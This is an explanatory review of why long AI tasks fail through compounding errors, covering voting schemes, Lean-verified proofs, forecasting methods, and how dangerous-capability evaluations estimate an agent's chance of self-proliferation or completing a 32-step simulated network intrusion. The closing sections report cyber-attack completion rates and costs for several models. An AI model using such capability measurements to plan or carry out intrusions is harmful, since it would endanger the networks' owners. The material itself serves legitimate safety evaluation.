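Whether the model is usually right matters far more than length. The next table shows the lead needed for a 95 percent chance of completing a million steps.

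| Accuracy on one step | Required lead k | Average votes per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.99 | 4 | 4.1 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 10 |
| 0.6 | 42 | 210 |
| 0.51 | 420 | 21,000 |

At 0.5 and below, no amount of voting is enough. (If the wrong replies differ from one another, the limit is lower, because the right answer only has to be the most common one.)

Voting can make a jump between models steeper. If the required lead, k, is fixed at 3 votes, cutting the error rate on each step from 2 percent to 1 and then to 0.5 percent raises success over a million steps from 0.02 percent to 36 and then 88 percent. Under the plain product formula, cutting errors to a quarter raises success from 0.02 percent to only 12 percent. The steeper jump results from holding k fixed. A user who wanted 95 percent success at all three error rates would need a k of 5, then 4, then 4, and would see a small drop in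 cost instead of a new ability.

### What voting needs

MAKER needs a task that splits into small steps. In the Tower of Hanoi, each call needs only the disks' positions and the previous move. Each call also has to cover few steps, because two replies that each contain many steps rarely agree on all of them. Under Meyerson and colleagues' cost formula, with p = 0.99 and a million steps, putting 100 steps in each call roughly doubles the total cost, and putting 1,000 in each multiplies it by about 17,000.

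The researchers also gave the model the plan. They acknowledge that a short program can solve the puzzle, and present the experiment as a test of carrying out instructions, not of finding a method. In a preliminary experiment on multiplication, GPT-4.1 mini also had to break up the problem, and votes across calls to the model determined how. The system solved every product of two five-digit numbers and 95 percent of those with six-digit numbers. This is some evidence that voting can help with planning, though multiplication has a well-known standard method.

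The derivation also assumes that a wrong vote doesn't make the next vote on the same step more likely to be wrong. Meyerson and colleagues checked this by running the model twice on 10,000 random moves, and found no move that it got wrong both times. This is a weak test, since at one error in a thousand each run would contain only about ten errors. In the full run, the first two votes were both wrong more often than chance would predict. This happened most when the software repaired badly formatted replies instead of discarding them.

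Move 10,241 took 18 votes to decide. In some replies, the model read one peg's list of disks from the wrong end, so it put disk 13 on top of disk 2. It wrote the resulting position in two different ways, which split the votes for the illegal move, and the right answer won.

### Steps that most votes get wrong

In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) tried voting on isolated steps in another puzzle, Checkers Jumping, and found that it often failed. In this puzzle, n red and n blue checkers face each other on a row with one empty cell, and the player has to swap the two groups by sliding and jumping. The solution takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. As in MAKER, they supplied the strategy, and each call produced one move and the new board. The last column of the table gives results for their own method, which lets the model look a few moves ahead. Every figure comes from 50 runs.

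| Model | n | Moves | Isolated steps with voting (k = 3) | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 11 | 143 | 76% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 12 | 168 | 16% | 56% |
| o4-mini | 13 | 195 | 0% | 76% |
| GPT-5.2 | 13 | 195 | 20% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14 | 224 | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15 | 255 | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16 | 288 | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 17 | 323 | 0% | 80% |

Length can't explain why GPT-5.2 with voting always completed 224 moves but never 255. Pushkin and Abbé sampled each step 50 times and found that the model was almost always right on most steps but wrong more than half the time on a few. Voting makes the right decision less likely on those few steps. If each sample has a 40 percent chance of being right, requiring a lead of 3 votes gives the right decision 23 percent of the time, and requiring a lead of 10 gives it only 2 percent of the time.

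In the typical mistake, the model chose a proper move but wrote out the new board incorrectly. o4-mini would drop one checker from a long run of identical red ones, and GPT-5.2 would add an extra blue one. Because the calls are isolated, the next one receives only the faulty board and has no earlier position to compare it with, so the mistake is permanent. Pushkin and Abbé suspect that numbering the checkers would prevent many of these errors, but they didn't test this.

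LEAD starts with n isolated votes on the next step and accepts the answer if they are unanimous. If they disagree, the model writes sequences of eight steps, some starting from the current position and some from the position before. The system discards any that contradict the step it has already accepted. The remaining sequences vote on the current step until one answer is three votes ahead.

Starting one step earlier helps because a step that is hard at the beginning of a reply may be easy in the middle of one. On the hardest step of the puzzle with n = 15, GPT-5.2 was right half the time when its sequence began there, 74 percent of the time when it began one step earlier, and every time when it began two steps earlier. The sequences that began one step earlier also got their first step right 74 percent of the time. So nearly all the sequences that got the first step right got the hard step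 right too, and LEAD keeps those. When Pushkin and Abbé used only sequences that began at the current position, o4-mini's success at n = 13 fell from 76 percent to zero.

Checking each step takes many tokens. For 195 moves, o4-mini used about 7 million tokens with LEAD and 1.5 million with voting alone. LEAD gives the model a better chance to correct itself before it accepts a step, but it never revises a step it has accepted. At n = 17, GPT-5.2's isolated votes were so often unanimous and wrong that the researchers raised the number of votes from 17 to 70, which made disagreement, and therefore look-ahead, more likely.

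### A proof that a computer checks

Votes only estimate which answer is right. In mathematics, a program can determine whether a proof is correct if it is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The largest example is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic found with the company's model Claude and released on November 20, 2026. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof has 175,187 files and about 17 million lines. Rubinstein's own checks found no error in any of the files. A second, independently written checker accepted all 1,484,729 definitions and theorems on which the result depends.

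A mathematical proof is one of the most strictly all-or-nothing outputs, since one invalid inference in a necessary part leaves the theorem unproved. If a model wrote a proof of 17.5 million lines in one go and made one fatal error per million lines on average, it would succeed about once in 40 million attempts.

But a model can write such a proof one intermediate theorem at a time, and Lean can check each one as soon as it is written. If the proof of a theorem fails, the model retries only that theorem and keeps the ones that have passed. Suppose there are N theorems and each attempt at one succeeds with probability q. The chance of proving all of them at the first attempt is q^N. With a checker, each theorem takes 1/q attempts on average, so the whole proof takes about N/q attempts.

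Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* gives a realistic value for N. Over 11 days, dozens of Claude agents wrote a 13-million-line Lean proof and proved 30,300 theorems. If each attempt at a theorem had a 50% chance of success, the agents would need about 60,600 attempts on average to prove them all, while the chance of 30,300 successes in a row is about 10⁻⁹¹²¹. The final proof used only 29,500 of the theorems, so about 800 led nowhere or became unnecessary. A wrong turn can ruin a single unbroken argument, but here the agents lost only the time they spent on it.

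Checking also works at much lower model accuracy than voting does. If a model proves a given theorem once in a hundred attempts, Lean will identify the one valid proof, whereas a vote would probably select a common mistake or produce no winner. In Miranda's chain, the model can take any number of wrong steps, because the system resamples until it gets a valid one and discards the rest.

The proof therefore doesn't show that Claude can write 17 million lines without a mistake. The published files contain only what passed, so nobody can calculate an error rate from them. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a Quanta Magazine report that Alpöge guided Claude through months of repeated attempts.

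Lean can't check whether the formal statement means what mathematicians intend, so people have to. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof one day after its release, partly because experts had already vetted the statement, which comes from Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, as a treemap* shows that two files contain all of the proof's claims, and the other 175,185 files support them. People have to judge those two files and the definitions behind them, but they can leave the rest to Lean.

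### One theorem at two lengths

On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, released a new version that proves the same five theorems in about 76,000 lines of code. They also wrote a more readable edition of about 300,000 lines. Rubinstein ran the short version through six checkers, and all six accepted it. The short version is about 155 times shorter than the original when both counts include comments and blank lines.

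The large reduction came from rewriting the proof, since deleting superfluous lines would not have achieved it. *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* (Jay, 2026) reports that one project could remove at most 8 percent of the original by cutting unused code. *News from the front lines of AI disruption* (Dehaye, 2026) reports that volunteers eventually trimmed the original by about a fifth, to 13.7 million lines. Replacing so much in five days was safe because the checker would immediately reject any rewritten part that no longer worked.

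The two versions are a problem for any argument that starts from the length of a task. With one fatal error per 100,000 lines and no checking, the short version would come out right 47 percent of the time and the original with a probability of about 10⁻⁷⁶, though both prove the same theorem. (This comparison somewhat favors the short version, since a line that does more is probably harder to get right.) The L in the product formula therefore describes a particular proof, not the theorem, which has many proofs of very different lengths.

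A proof's length also depends on which tools already exist. Jay reports that the final argument takes up only 6.6 percent of the original proof, or a little over a million lines, and that the rest builds tools it needs, many of which Mathlib lacked. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) explains that once such tools are in the library, later proofs can use them without repeating them. The next theorem in the area may therefore need a much shorter proof than it would have a month earlier.

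Solving the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks takes at least 1,048,575 moves, but the answer has to be that long only if it must list every move. A program of a few lines can print the moves, and it also solves the puzzle.

Short solutions can still be hard to find. Sernau's team started from a complete, verified proof of 17 million lines, and quite possibly nobody would have found the 76,000-line version without it.

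### Where correction fails

Most work has no equivalent of Lean. No program can certify a business plan or a historical essay, and even for software, tests usually cover only some of what the code should do. An imperfect checker allows longer tasks to succeed but doesn't remove the limit on length. Suppose half of a model's attempts at each step are right, and the checker accepts every right attempt but also 1 percent of the wrong ones. About 1 percent of the accepted steps are then wrong, and a task of 1,000 steps succeeds about once in 20,000 tries. Retrying makes this worse for a weak model, because the system keeps generating wrong attempts until the checker accepts one. If only 1 percent of the model's attempts are right, about half of the steps the same checker accepts are wrong.

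Some actions can't be repeated. A system can vote on whether to send a payment, since votes are only proposals, but it can't send the payment ten times and keep the best result. Look-ahead works in a puzzle because the rules determine what each move will do, but an agent that writes to a customer can only guess at the reply. Checking an action afterwards helps only if someone can still undo the damage.

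Shared mistakes limit what voting can achieve, however large k is. If one step in 100,000 is a step the model usually gets wrong, a million-step task contains about ten such steps and has a 0.005 percent chance of containing none. MAKER's perfect run shows that such steps are very rare in the Tower of Hanoi, but the results on Checkers Jumping show that they can occur within 200 moves of another simple puzzle. Pushkin and Abbé found that different models mostly fail on different steps, so a vote among several models might avoid some of these mistakes. Similarly, the people who verified the Riemann proof ran it through checkers written by different programmers in different languages, so that a bug in one would be unlikely to recur in the others.

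## Predicting full success from partial measures

If exact-match scores jump only because of how researchers score answers, smooth measures taken on small models should predict how often a larger model gets the whole answer right. Predicting this is a harder test than re-scoring old answers, because researchers who re-score already know where the jump was. Researchers have tried such predictions on coding and math problems and multiple-choice exams. They first have to measure small models' success rates, which are often too low for an ordinary test to detect.

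### What a test of 100 questions can detect

Suppose a model has a 0.1 percent chance of success on each of 100 questions and answers each once. It will score zero about 90 percent of the time.

| True success rate | Chance of scoring zero on 100 questions | Attempts needed for a 95% chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 5% | about 100 |
| 1% | 37% | about 300 |
| 0.1% | 90% | about 3,000 |
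| 0.001% | 99.9% | about 300,000 |

A score of zero out of 100 therefore shows only that the true success rate is probably below 3 percent. Models can improve a lot while staying below that level. In the invented model family used earlier, the success rate on a ten-token answer rises about 250-fold between 100 million and 500 million parameters, from 0.005 to 1.1 percent. Both models would score zero on a 100-question test about a third of the time.

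One remedy is to add questions, as Schaeffer and colleagues did for GPT-3's arithmetic. When good questions are scarce, researchers can instead sample many answers to each. A single success is still a poor basis for a forecast, because one success in 1,000 attempts is compatible with true success rates from about 0.003 to 0.6 percent.

### OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4

In OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company describes forecasting GPT-4's results on HumanEval, a set of problems that ask for a short Python function. OpenAI extrapolated from models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computation. It fitted the curve

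−(average of ln(pass rate)) = αC^(−k)

where C is the computation used in training, and α and k are positive constants. The product formula gives a curve of the same shape if the loss per token falls as a power law.

OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. The forecast was very accurate for the third-easiest group, the only one OpenAI plotted, and almost as good for most of the others. The main exception was the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

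Averaging the logarithm of the pass rate gives a different result from measuring the share of problems solved. If a model passes one problem 1 percent of the time and another 81 percent of the time, it solves 41 percent on average, but the average logarithm corresponds to a pass rate of 9 percent. The method needs pass rates above zero, so OpenAI fitted the curve only to problems that every model in the fit had solved at least once in a large number of samples. The forecast therefore shows that low success rates can rise predictably, but it doesn't cover problems that the small models never solved, where a sudden new ability would appear.

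OpenAI also reports a task on which extrapolation would have failed. Larger models had been doing worse on Hindsight Neglect, which tests whether a model can judge a bet without being influenced by its outcome, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. Berti and colleagues note that OpenAI did not disclose its forecasting method, so other researchers can't fully check the HumanEval result.

### Sampling until an answer is right

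Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) publicly tried something similar in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*. Their method, PassUntil, samples answers to a question until r are right, with r set to 1 or 2, and estimates the success rate as r divided by the number of samples. They allowed up to 100,000 samples per question, enough to detect success rates of around 1 in 100,000.

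Stopping so early biases the estimate upward. If the true rate is 0.1 percent and sampling stops at the first success (r = 1), the average estimate is about 0.7 percent, because a lucky early success produces a very high estimate. Waiting for a second success lowers the average to about 0.2 percent. With r = 1, the bias is proportionally larger for low rates than for high ones, which can bend the curve that a forecaster extrapolates.

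Hu and colleagues trained two series of models, one on code and the other on code and general text. They used models with 0.03 to 1.5 billion parameters to predict the results of one with 2.4 billion. They made one forecast by fitting a single curve to the average success rate, and another by fitting a curve to each question, also using the loss on the reference answer where a question had too few successes.

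| Task | Actual success rate | Forecast from one curve | Forecast from a curve per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, first series | 5.99% | 6.55% | 5.99% |
| HumanEval, second series | 4.28% | 5.19% | 4.40% |
| Working out dates | 0.346% | 0.377% | 0.352% |
| Naming a film from emojis | 0.261% | 0.238% | 0.311% |

The paper's headline figure, a deviation of 0.05 percent, is the best of these eight results, and the worst is 21 percent. Forecasting within about a fifth of the true value is still impressive for success rates this low, especially on the emoji task, which other researchers had cited as an example of emergence. But the extrapolation was short. The target model had only 1.6 times as many parameters as the largest model used for the forecast, and used about 2.6 times the training computation.

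Forecasting would have been harder on a set of eight tasks with deliberately unusual patterns. On five, success grew faster with model size than the power law predicts, so a forecast from the smallest models would have been too low. On the other three, at least one of the two smallest models never succeeded in 100,000 samples.

Hu and colleagues prove that long answers slow this growth rather than speed it up. If success on each step follows its own power law, success on all the steps together improves more slowly than a single power law fitted to the small models would predict. The easy steps improve quickly at first, and then the hardest step limits overall success.

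For example, suppose a task has two steps, and −ln P is 9 for the first step and 1 for the second in the smallest model. Each tenfold increase in size divides the first number by ten and the second by two. The totals for three model sizes are then 10, 1.4 and 0.34, giving success rates of 0.005, 25 and 71 percent. A power law fitted to the first two totals would predict 82 percent for the third model. Compounding over steps can therefore make a forecast too high, but it can't explain why a model does better than the forecast.

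The proof assumes that the model learns no step abruptly. Hu and colleagues suggest instead that a model may contain several mechanisms for solving a task, any one of which is enough. If a mechanism that improves quickly overtakes one that improves slowly, performance grows faster. A curve based on two such mechanisms fitted the data better, but it has more adjustable constants. The researchers acknowledge that they tested the idea only superficially.

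### From one part of an answer to all of it

A forecaster may know when models will reliably get one part of an answer right and want to predict when they will get every part right. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (Alpay and Alakkad, 2026) derives a rule for this. If the error on each part shrinks in proportion to scale^(−α), getting all k parts right at a given rate takes about k^(1/α) times the scale needed to get one part right at that rate. With α = 0.5, as in the invented model family, ten parts take about 100 times the scale needed for one.

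Under this rule, the forecast is also sensitive to modest errors in the exponent α, which the forecaster has to estimate from small models. The factor is 46 with α = 0.6 and 316 with α = 0.4, so the predicted scale changes almost sevenfold.

Alpay and Alakkad also tested a group of weak and mid-range models on answers with several fields. The exact-match score stayed near zero until a single system succeeded, while a partial-credit score rose smoothly across the group. The mirage account predicts this pattern, but one success isn't enough to tell whether the jump came at the scale the rule gives.

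### Why multiple-choice scores resist prediction

PassUntil doesn't work for multiple-choice questions, because a model that guesses among four options is right a quarter of the time. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) looked for the point at which these scores become hard to predict. They measured how closely each question's score followed training computation, across five model families and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks.

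They began with the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right option, out of everything it might write. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the correlation between this measure and computation was above 0.75 for about 90 percent of questions. When they divided the right option's probability by the total for all the listed options, as multiple-choice scoring does, that share fell to about 40 percent. Converting the result to a Brier score made little difference, and converting it to accuracy weakened the correlation further.

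The cause is the probability the model gives to the wrong options. If a model gives the right option a probability of 0.4 and each of three wrong ones 0.2, it answers correctly. If it gives one wrong option 0.6 and the other two nothing, it answers incorrectly, although the right option still has 0.4. Among models that gave the right option the same probability, the probability of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude. These variations don't simply cancel out over many questions, because the model gets a question wrong whenever any wrong option is more probable than the right one.

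This result is awkward for the mirage paper, which three of the same researchers wrote. In that paper, switching to the Brier score turned LaMDA's sudden jumps into smooth curves. In the later study, the Brier score was hardly more predictable than the step before it, so a measure can remove a jump without making the next model's score predictable. Schaeffer and colleagues did find that the probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together, which might make it possible to forecast each option separately. They left that for later work, and their study measured correlations but made no forecasts.

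### Forecasts from worked solutions

Another approach is to give a model a correct solution and measure how well it predicts each token. Even a model that can't solve the problem may assign a fairly high probability to the correct next step when given the earlier ones.

Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, tested checkpoints from Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters on 128 grade-school math problems from GSM8K and 128 competition problems from MATH. They tried to predict the success rate of the checkpoint that took the most computation to train, using checkpoints that took less. They compared three predictors: total computation, the combination of model size and training tokens, and the probability the models assigned to the reference solutions.

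On GSM8K, forecasts based on computation were reliable only if the fit included models within a factor of about 100 of the target's computation. The error then leveled off at about 10 percent of −ln(pass rate). For a true pass rate of 1 percent, an error of that size puts the forecast between about 0.6 and 1.6 percent. The constants in the formula based on reference solutions were far more stable, hardly changing even when the fit used only models with 100,000 times less computation than the target. But that formula's forecasts were about as accurate as those based on computation, and on MATH its exponent was stable over only a factor of about 100 in computation.

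These formulas also apply only to models trained in similar ways. The computation curve for a single attempt at GSM8K levels off at −ln(pass rate) ≈ 2, which would limit Pythia-like models to a pass rate of about 14 percent however much computation they had. GPT-4 scored 92 percent, although OpenAI had included part of GSM8K's training set in its training data.

*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, May 2026) uses more than the probability a model assigns to a solution. It records several statistics at each token of an expert's solution, such as how uncertain the model is and whether the expert's token is among the model's top five predictions. Weighting the tokens in different ways turns these statistics into 80 measures.

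They first used combinations of these measures to rank 18 models on six hard reasoning benchmarks, including competition math and programming. On benchmarks left out of the fitting, the predicted and actual rankings had an average correlation of 0.81, compared with 0.54 for the best single measure chosen in the same way and 0.36 for a ranking by loss on general web text. A ranking can help a developer choose between models, but it doesn't show when a model will reach a given success rate.

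Patel and colleagues ran the test closest to a forecast, using OLMo-3-7B, an open model with published checkpoints. They fitted curves to the first 80,000 training steps and predicted accuracy after 1.4 million steps, about 18 times as much training. Over ten multiple-choice benchmarks, their method's typical error was 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for a forecast from loss and 5.5 for one from computation. Their method was best on only five of the ten, and on OpenBookQA its error was 6.9 points, while the forecast from computation was almost exact.

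On the hard reasoning benchmarks, Patel and colleagues extrapolated their own measures successfully but did not show that they could extrapolate accuracy. They did not test agents. They also cite Lourie and colleagues (2025), who found that only a minority of scaling laws for benchmark scores extrapolate reliably.

### Splitting an agent's task into milestones

An agent's task may take hours, so running it thousands of times to measure a tiny success rate is rarely practical. Phuong and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, proposed dividing the task into stages that the agent must complete in order. Testers start the agent at the beginning of each stage, as if it had completed the earlier ones, and measure how often it completes that stage. The estimate for the whole task is the product:

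P(task) = P(stage 1) × P(stage 2 | stage 1) × … × P(stage n | stage n − 1)

If a task has five stages, each with a 30 percent success rate, the estimated rate of full success is 0.3⁵, or 0.24 percent. A tester who ran the whole task would need about 410 attempts, on average, to see one success. The typical error in the estimate would be about 35 percent of its value with 100 runs of each stage, compared with about 90 percent with 500 runs of the whole task.

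The method estimates what the current model can do and doesn't predict how the next one will perform, but it gives a forecaster rates that are high enough to track. If the success rate at each stage rose from 30 to 60 percent, success on the whole task would rise from 0.24 to 7.8 percent. At 90 percent per stage, it would be 59 percent.

Phuong and colleagues used the method to test whether agents could set themselves up independently and acquire resources. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes one task with four stages, on which Gemini 1.0 Pro and Ultra each failed all ten runs of every stage. Phuong and colleagues put the chance of completing the whole task below 1 in 2,700. Forty failed runs of the whole task would have shown only that the chance was below about 9 percent, so the much lower bound depends almost entirely on the assumption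 that the stage probabilities multiply.

Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, tested that assumption on ten tasks, mostly from GAIA. They ran each whole task 100 times and each stage 100 times, mainly with GPT-4o. When they counted a run as successful only if the agent gave the right value at every stage, in order, the estimates were good, and the true success rate fell outside the 97.5% interval for just one task. When they graded only the final answer, as a user would, the method consistently underestimated the true rate, which fell outside the interval for seven of the ten tasks.

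The errors go in this direction because the product counts only one route to the answer. An agent may skip a stage, do the stages in a different order or get an intermediate value wrong and still finish correctly. Højmark and colleagues chose tasks in which each stage depended on the one before, so they expect larger errors on open-ended work such as debugging a big program. Their test also provides little evidence about very rare successes, since 100 runs of a task with a 0.24 percent success rate would usually show none.

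Testing each stage from a prepared starting point can cause another error. Suppose an agent chooses a good approach in 30 percent of its runs and completes all five stages in those runs, but fails every stage in the rest. If each stage is tested separately with a fresh start, the agent passes each one 30 percent of the time. Multiplying the five rates predicts a 0.24 percent success rate for the whole task, although the agent actually completes it 30 percent of the time. Højmark and colleagues reduced this problem by starting each stage from the agent's own successful runs, whereas Phuong and colleagues used solutions written by people.

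It also matters whether an agent keeps its progress after a failure. In the five-stage example, an agent that has to start over after every failure needs an average of about 590 attempts at individual stages to complete the task. If it keeps each stage it has completed, it needs about 17. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues applied similar reasoning to the Gemini results. Assuming that the prepared stages are at least as easy as those an agent would really face, they calculated that an agent that starts over after every failure could make 185 stage attempts before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1 percent, while one that keeps its progress could make only 10.

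Phuong and colleagues' second method is for tasks on which the agent fails a stage completely. The model proposes several next actions, ranked by the probability it assigns them, and an expert picks the first useful one. If that is number i on the list, the method multiplies the estimated success rate by 1/(i(i + 1)). Even when the expert always picks the first proposal, each step halves the estimate, so an agent that needs no help over ten steps gets an estimate of 0.1 percent. In Højmark and colleagues' test, these estimates had little relation to the true success rates and were far too low for every task, which is worse than being too high when testing for dangerous abilities.

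### Which forecasts came before the result

A backtest lets the researcher choose the formula, benchmark and models after seeing the data, so forecasts made in advance are stronger evidence. OpenAI registered its HumanEval forecast before GPT-4 finished training and used only information available before training began. Hu and colleagues also say they made their code forecast before training, but they report two methods with different answers, and it isn't clear which they would have committed to.

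| Forecast | Target's training computation, compared with the largest model or checkpoint used | Made in advance? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4 on HumanEval | at least 1,000 times | Yes | Accurate except on the easiest problems; hardest 15 left out |
| Hu and colleagues, code and two puzzle tasks | 2.6 times | Described as such for code | Errors from 0.05 to 21% of the true rate |
| Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), Pythia on GSM8K | up to about 100 times | No | Error of about 10% in −ln(pass rate) |
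| Patel and colleagues, OLMo-3-7B on multiple choice | 18 times | No | Typical error of 2.4 points |

None of these targets was an agent working on a long task. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) did forecast agents' benchmark scores, but it used trends across models instead of partial success on the tasks. It compared predicting a score directly from computation or release date with first predicting a general measure of ability, such as a rating based on human preferences, and then predicting the score from that measure. But according to Apollo Research's summary, the backtest used 38 models from a leaderboard of general language-model benchmarks, so it doesn't show how well the methods work for agents. Extrapolating METR's time horizons likewise predicts an average over many tasks and doesn't predict when an agent will first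 complete a particular one.

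## When all-or-nothing scoring is fair

Wei defends exact match with the example of someone who asks a chatbot for 15 + 23 and has no use for any answer but 38. He grants that 37 is closer than −2.591, but thinks partial credit for 37 wouldn't help test whether a model can add, and that any rule for awarding it would be arbitrary. The choice of metric also matters because researchers try to raise whatever score a benchmark reports. If a multiplication test gave credit for each correct digit, developers could raise their scores with the digit shortcuts that Dziri and colleagues found.

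Schaeffer and colleagues see value in measuring right answers. They call the task and the measure "distinct and meaningful choices" and advise anyone who chooses accuracy to use enough test questions. But they object to treating a jump in a score as evidence, on its own, of a jump in the model, because the measure can produce the jump in the score.

These positions are compatible, since Wei is discussing what an answer is worth, while Schaeffer and colleagues are explaining the shape of a curve. *Emergent abilities and grokking*, an essay by the computer scientist Boaz Barak on the blog Windows on Theory, compares the situation to an athlete learning to clear a one-meter hurdle. If the athlete's jumps vary around their average with a standard deviation of 5 centimeters, then raising the average from 90 to 110 centimeters raises the share of successful jumps from 2 to 98 percent. The athlete's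 jumps get higher gradually, but the change from hitting nearly every hurdle to clearing nearly every one is real.

Wei's criticism that the metric is arbitrary applies to edit distance but not to the log-probability of the right answer. If the right answer is 38 and a model gives it a log-probability of −4.6, the model will write 38 about 1 percent of the time when it samples. That percentage is its exact-match rate, and we can calculate it without sampling until the model gets the answer right.

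### What they still disagree about

Most of the remaining dispute is about prediction. Wei writes that a smooth measure would be very significant if it predicted exact match, but that he had seen no substantial evidence that any did. Later forecasts of coding and math results partly meet his condition, though only for problems that small models sometimes solve. In Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*, the computer scientist Tianshi Li objects that the mirage paper doesn't explain how to predict which measures will improve abruptly, or when. Tamkin praises the paper for separating the contributions of individual steps, but wants a science of prediction to answer "How do we not get surprised by the next generation of models?"

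Barak doubts that such a science can always work from the parts of a task, because for many real tasks nobody knows how to split the work into predictable parts until someone has solved it. A developer might therefore predict a model's loss precisely and still not know which tasks it will solve that a model with a tenth of the computation can't. In Barak's own research, when networks learned to tell whether a few particular bits contained an odd number of ones, both the error and the loss dropped abruptly, although the networks' weights on those bits had been growing more gradually. A researcher can follow those weights only after solving the problem, because the solution is knowing which bits matter.

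Slides from a March 2026 meeting of ReFORM, a Stanford reading group, raise a different doubt by questioning whether many of the abilities people care about are smooth functions of per-token probabilities. They note that sudden transitions are common in mathematics. One of their examples is a random graph, in which each pair of points is linked with a fixed probability. With 1,000 points and a link probability of 1 percent, there is about a 4 percent chance that the graph contains a group of four points all linked to one another. With a link probability of 3 percent, such a group almost certainly exists.

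When a model samples its output, its chance of success is, strictly speaking, always a smooth function of its token probabilities. It is the sum of the probabilities of all acceptable outputs, each of which is a product of token probabilities. But this function can be very steep, and open-ended work may have so many acceptable outputs that the probability of one reference answer is a poor guide to the chance of success.

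### Two questions about a task

Whether exact match is fair depends on how people use the output, particularly whether a nearly right output has any value and whether someone can fix an error before it does harm.

| Output | Is a nearly right version useful? | Can someone repair an error in time? | Suitable score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum on an invoice | No | Rarely, because few people recalculate it | Exact match |
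| Transliteration | Usually | Yes, a reader can correct a symbol | Edit distance |
| Program with tests | Not until it works | Often, because the tests expose errors | Pass or fail after repairs, plus their cost |
| Essay | Yes | Yes, an editor can revise it | Graded judgment |
| Irreversible action by an agent | No, and it may do harm | No | Pass or fail, with a penalty for harm |

Whether all-or-nothing scoring is fair depends on how the output will be used as much as on the task. For a rough budget, 376 is nearly as good as the correct answer, 378. A phonetic transcription with one wrong symbol is still a good draft, but a name on a passport must be spelled exactly right. A clumsy paragraph does little harm to an essay, while an invented quotation can discredit an entire court filing.

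The share of tests a program passes is a flawed measure of partial credit, because a function that does nothing will pass every test whose expected output is empty. Letting the model run the tests, revise its code and submit a final version is more informative. Scoring only the first draft would count errors that the model could fix before the user sees the code. This method depends on the tests, because an error that none of them catches will still reach the user.

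Exact match is too lenient for irreversible actions. Suppose one agent sends a payment to the wrong account and another stops to ask for confirmation. Both get 0, although only the first lost money. If a correct action is worth 1 and a wrong one is worth −99, acting is better than doing nothing only if the agent is right more than 99 percent of the time.

If the answer to both questions is no, the product formula applies to the user's experience as well as to the test. A modest gain in per-token accuracy can then make a useless system useful, and a steep rise in the score reflects this accurately.

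### What the score is for

A company deciding whether to use a model today needs to know how often it fully succeeds, with whatever checking and retries the company can afford. Researchers tracking progress need a score that is neither stuck at zero nor close to its maximum. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, sets different token limits for different purposes. According to *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI allows only 2.5 million tokens per attempt on its short hacking tasks, because without the cap the newest models succeed too often for it to calculate a time horizon. It allows up to 100 million in its simulated attacks on whole networks, where it wants to see how far a model can get.

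Someone looking for signs of danger has to answer the two questions from an attacker's point of view. A half-finished intrusion can be valuable to someone who can finish it, and an attacker may be free to try again. If a model completes an attack in one attempt out of ten, ten independent attempts have a 65 percent chance of at least one success. A 100-million-token run with Claude Opus 4.6 costs roughly $85, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* A criminal could therefore find a model useful even if its success rate is too low for a business.

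Safety policies still tend to set their thresholds at full success. Under OpenAI's rules, one way for a model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity is to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, from start to finish, given only a general goal. A test of complete attacks can show that a model has reached this threshold, but a useful warning has to come earlier, while the model still fails to complete such attacks.

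### Steps and completions on one network

AISI publishes both kinds of number for The Last Ones, a simulated company network with about 20 machines. An attack takes 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to full control, and AISI estimates a human expert would need about 20 hours. The figures below come from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* and from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which AISI wrote with CAISI, its American counterpart. Each model had ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens. The last column gives the number of completions expected from the average number of steps if every step had the same chance of success and a run ended at the first failure.

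| Model | Average steps out of 32 | Full completions out of 10 | Expected completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 | 2.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 22 | 3 | 4.6 |
| Most capable US models (July 2026) | 28.5 | 6 and 7 | 8.0 |

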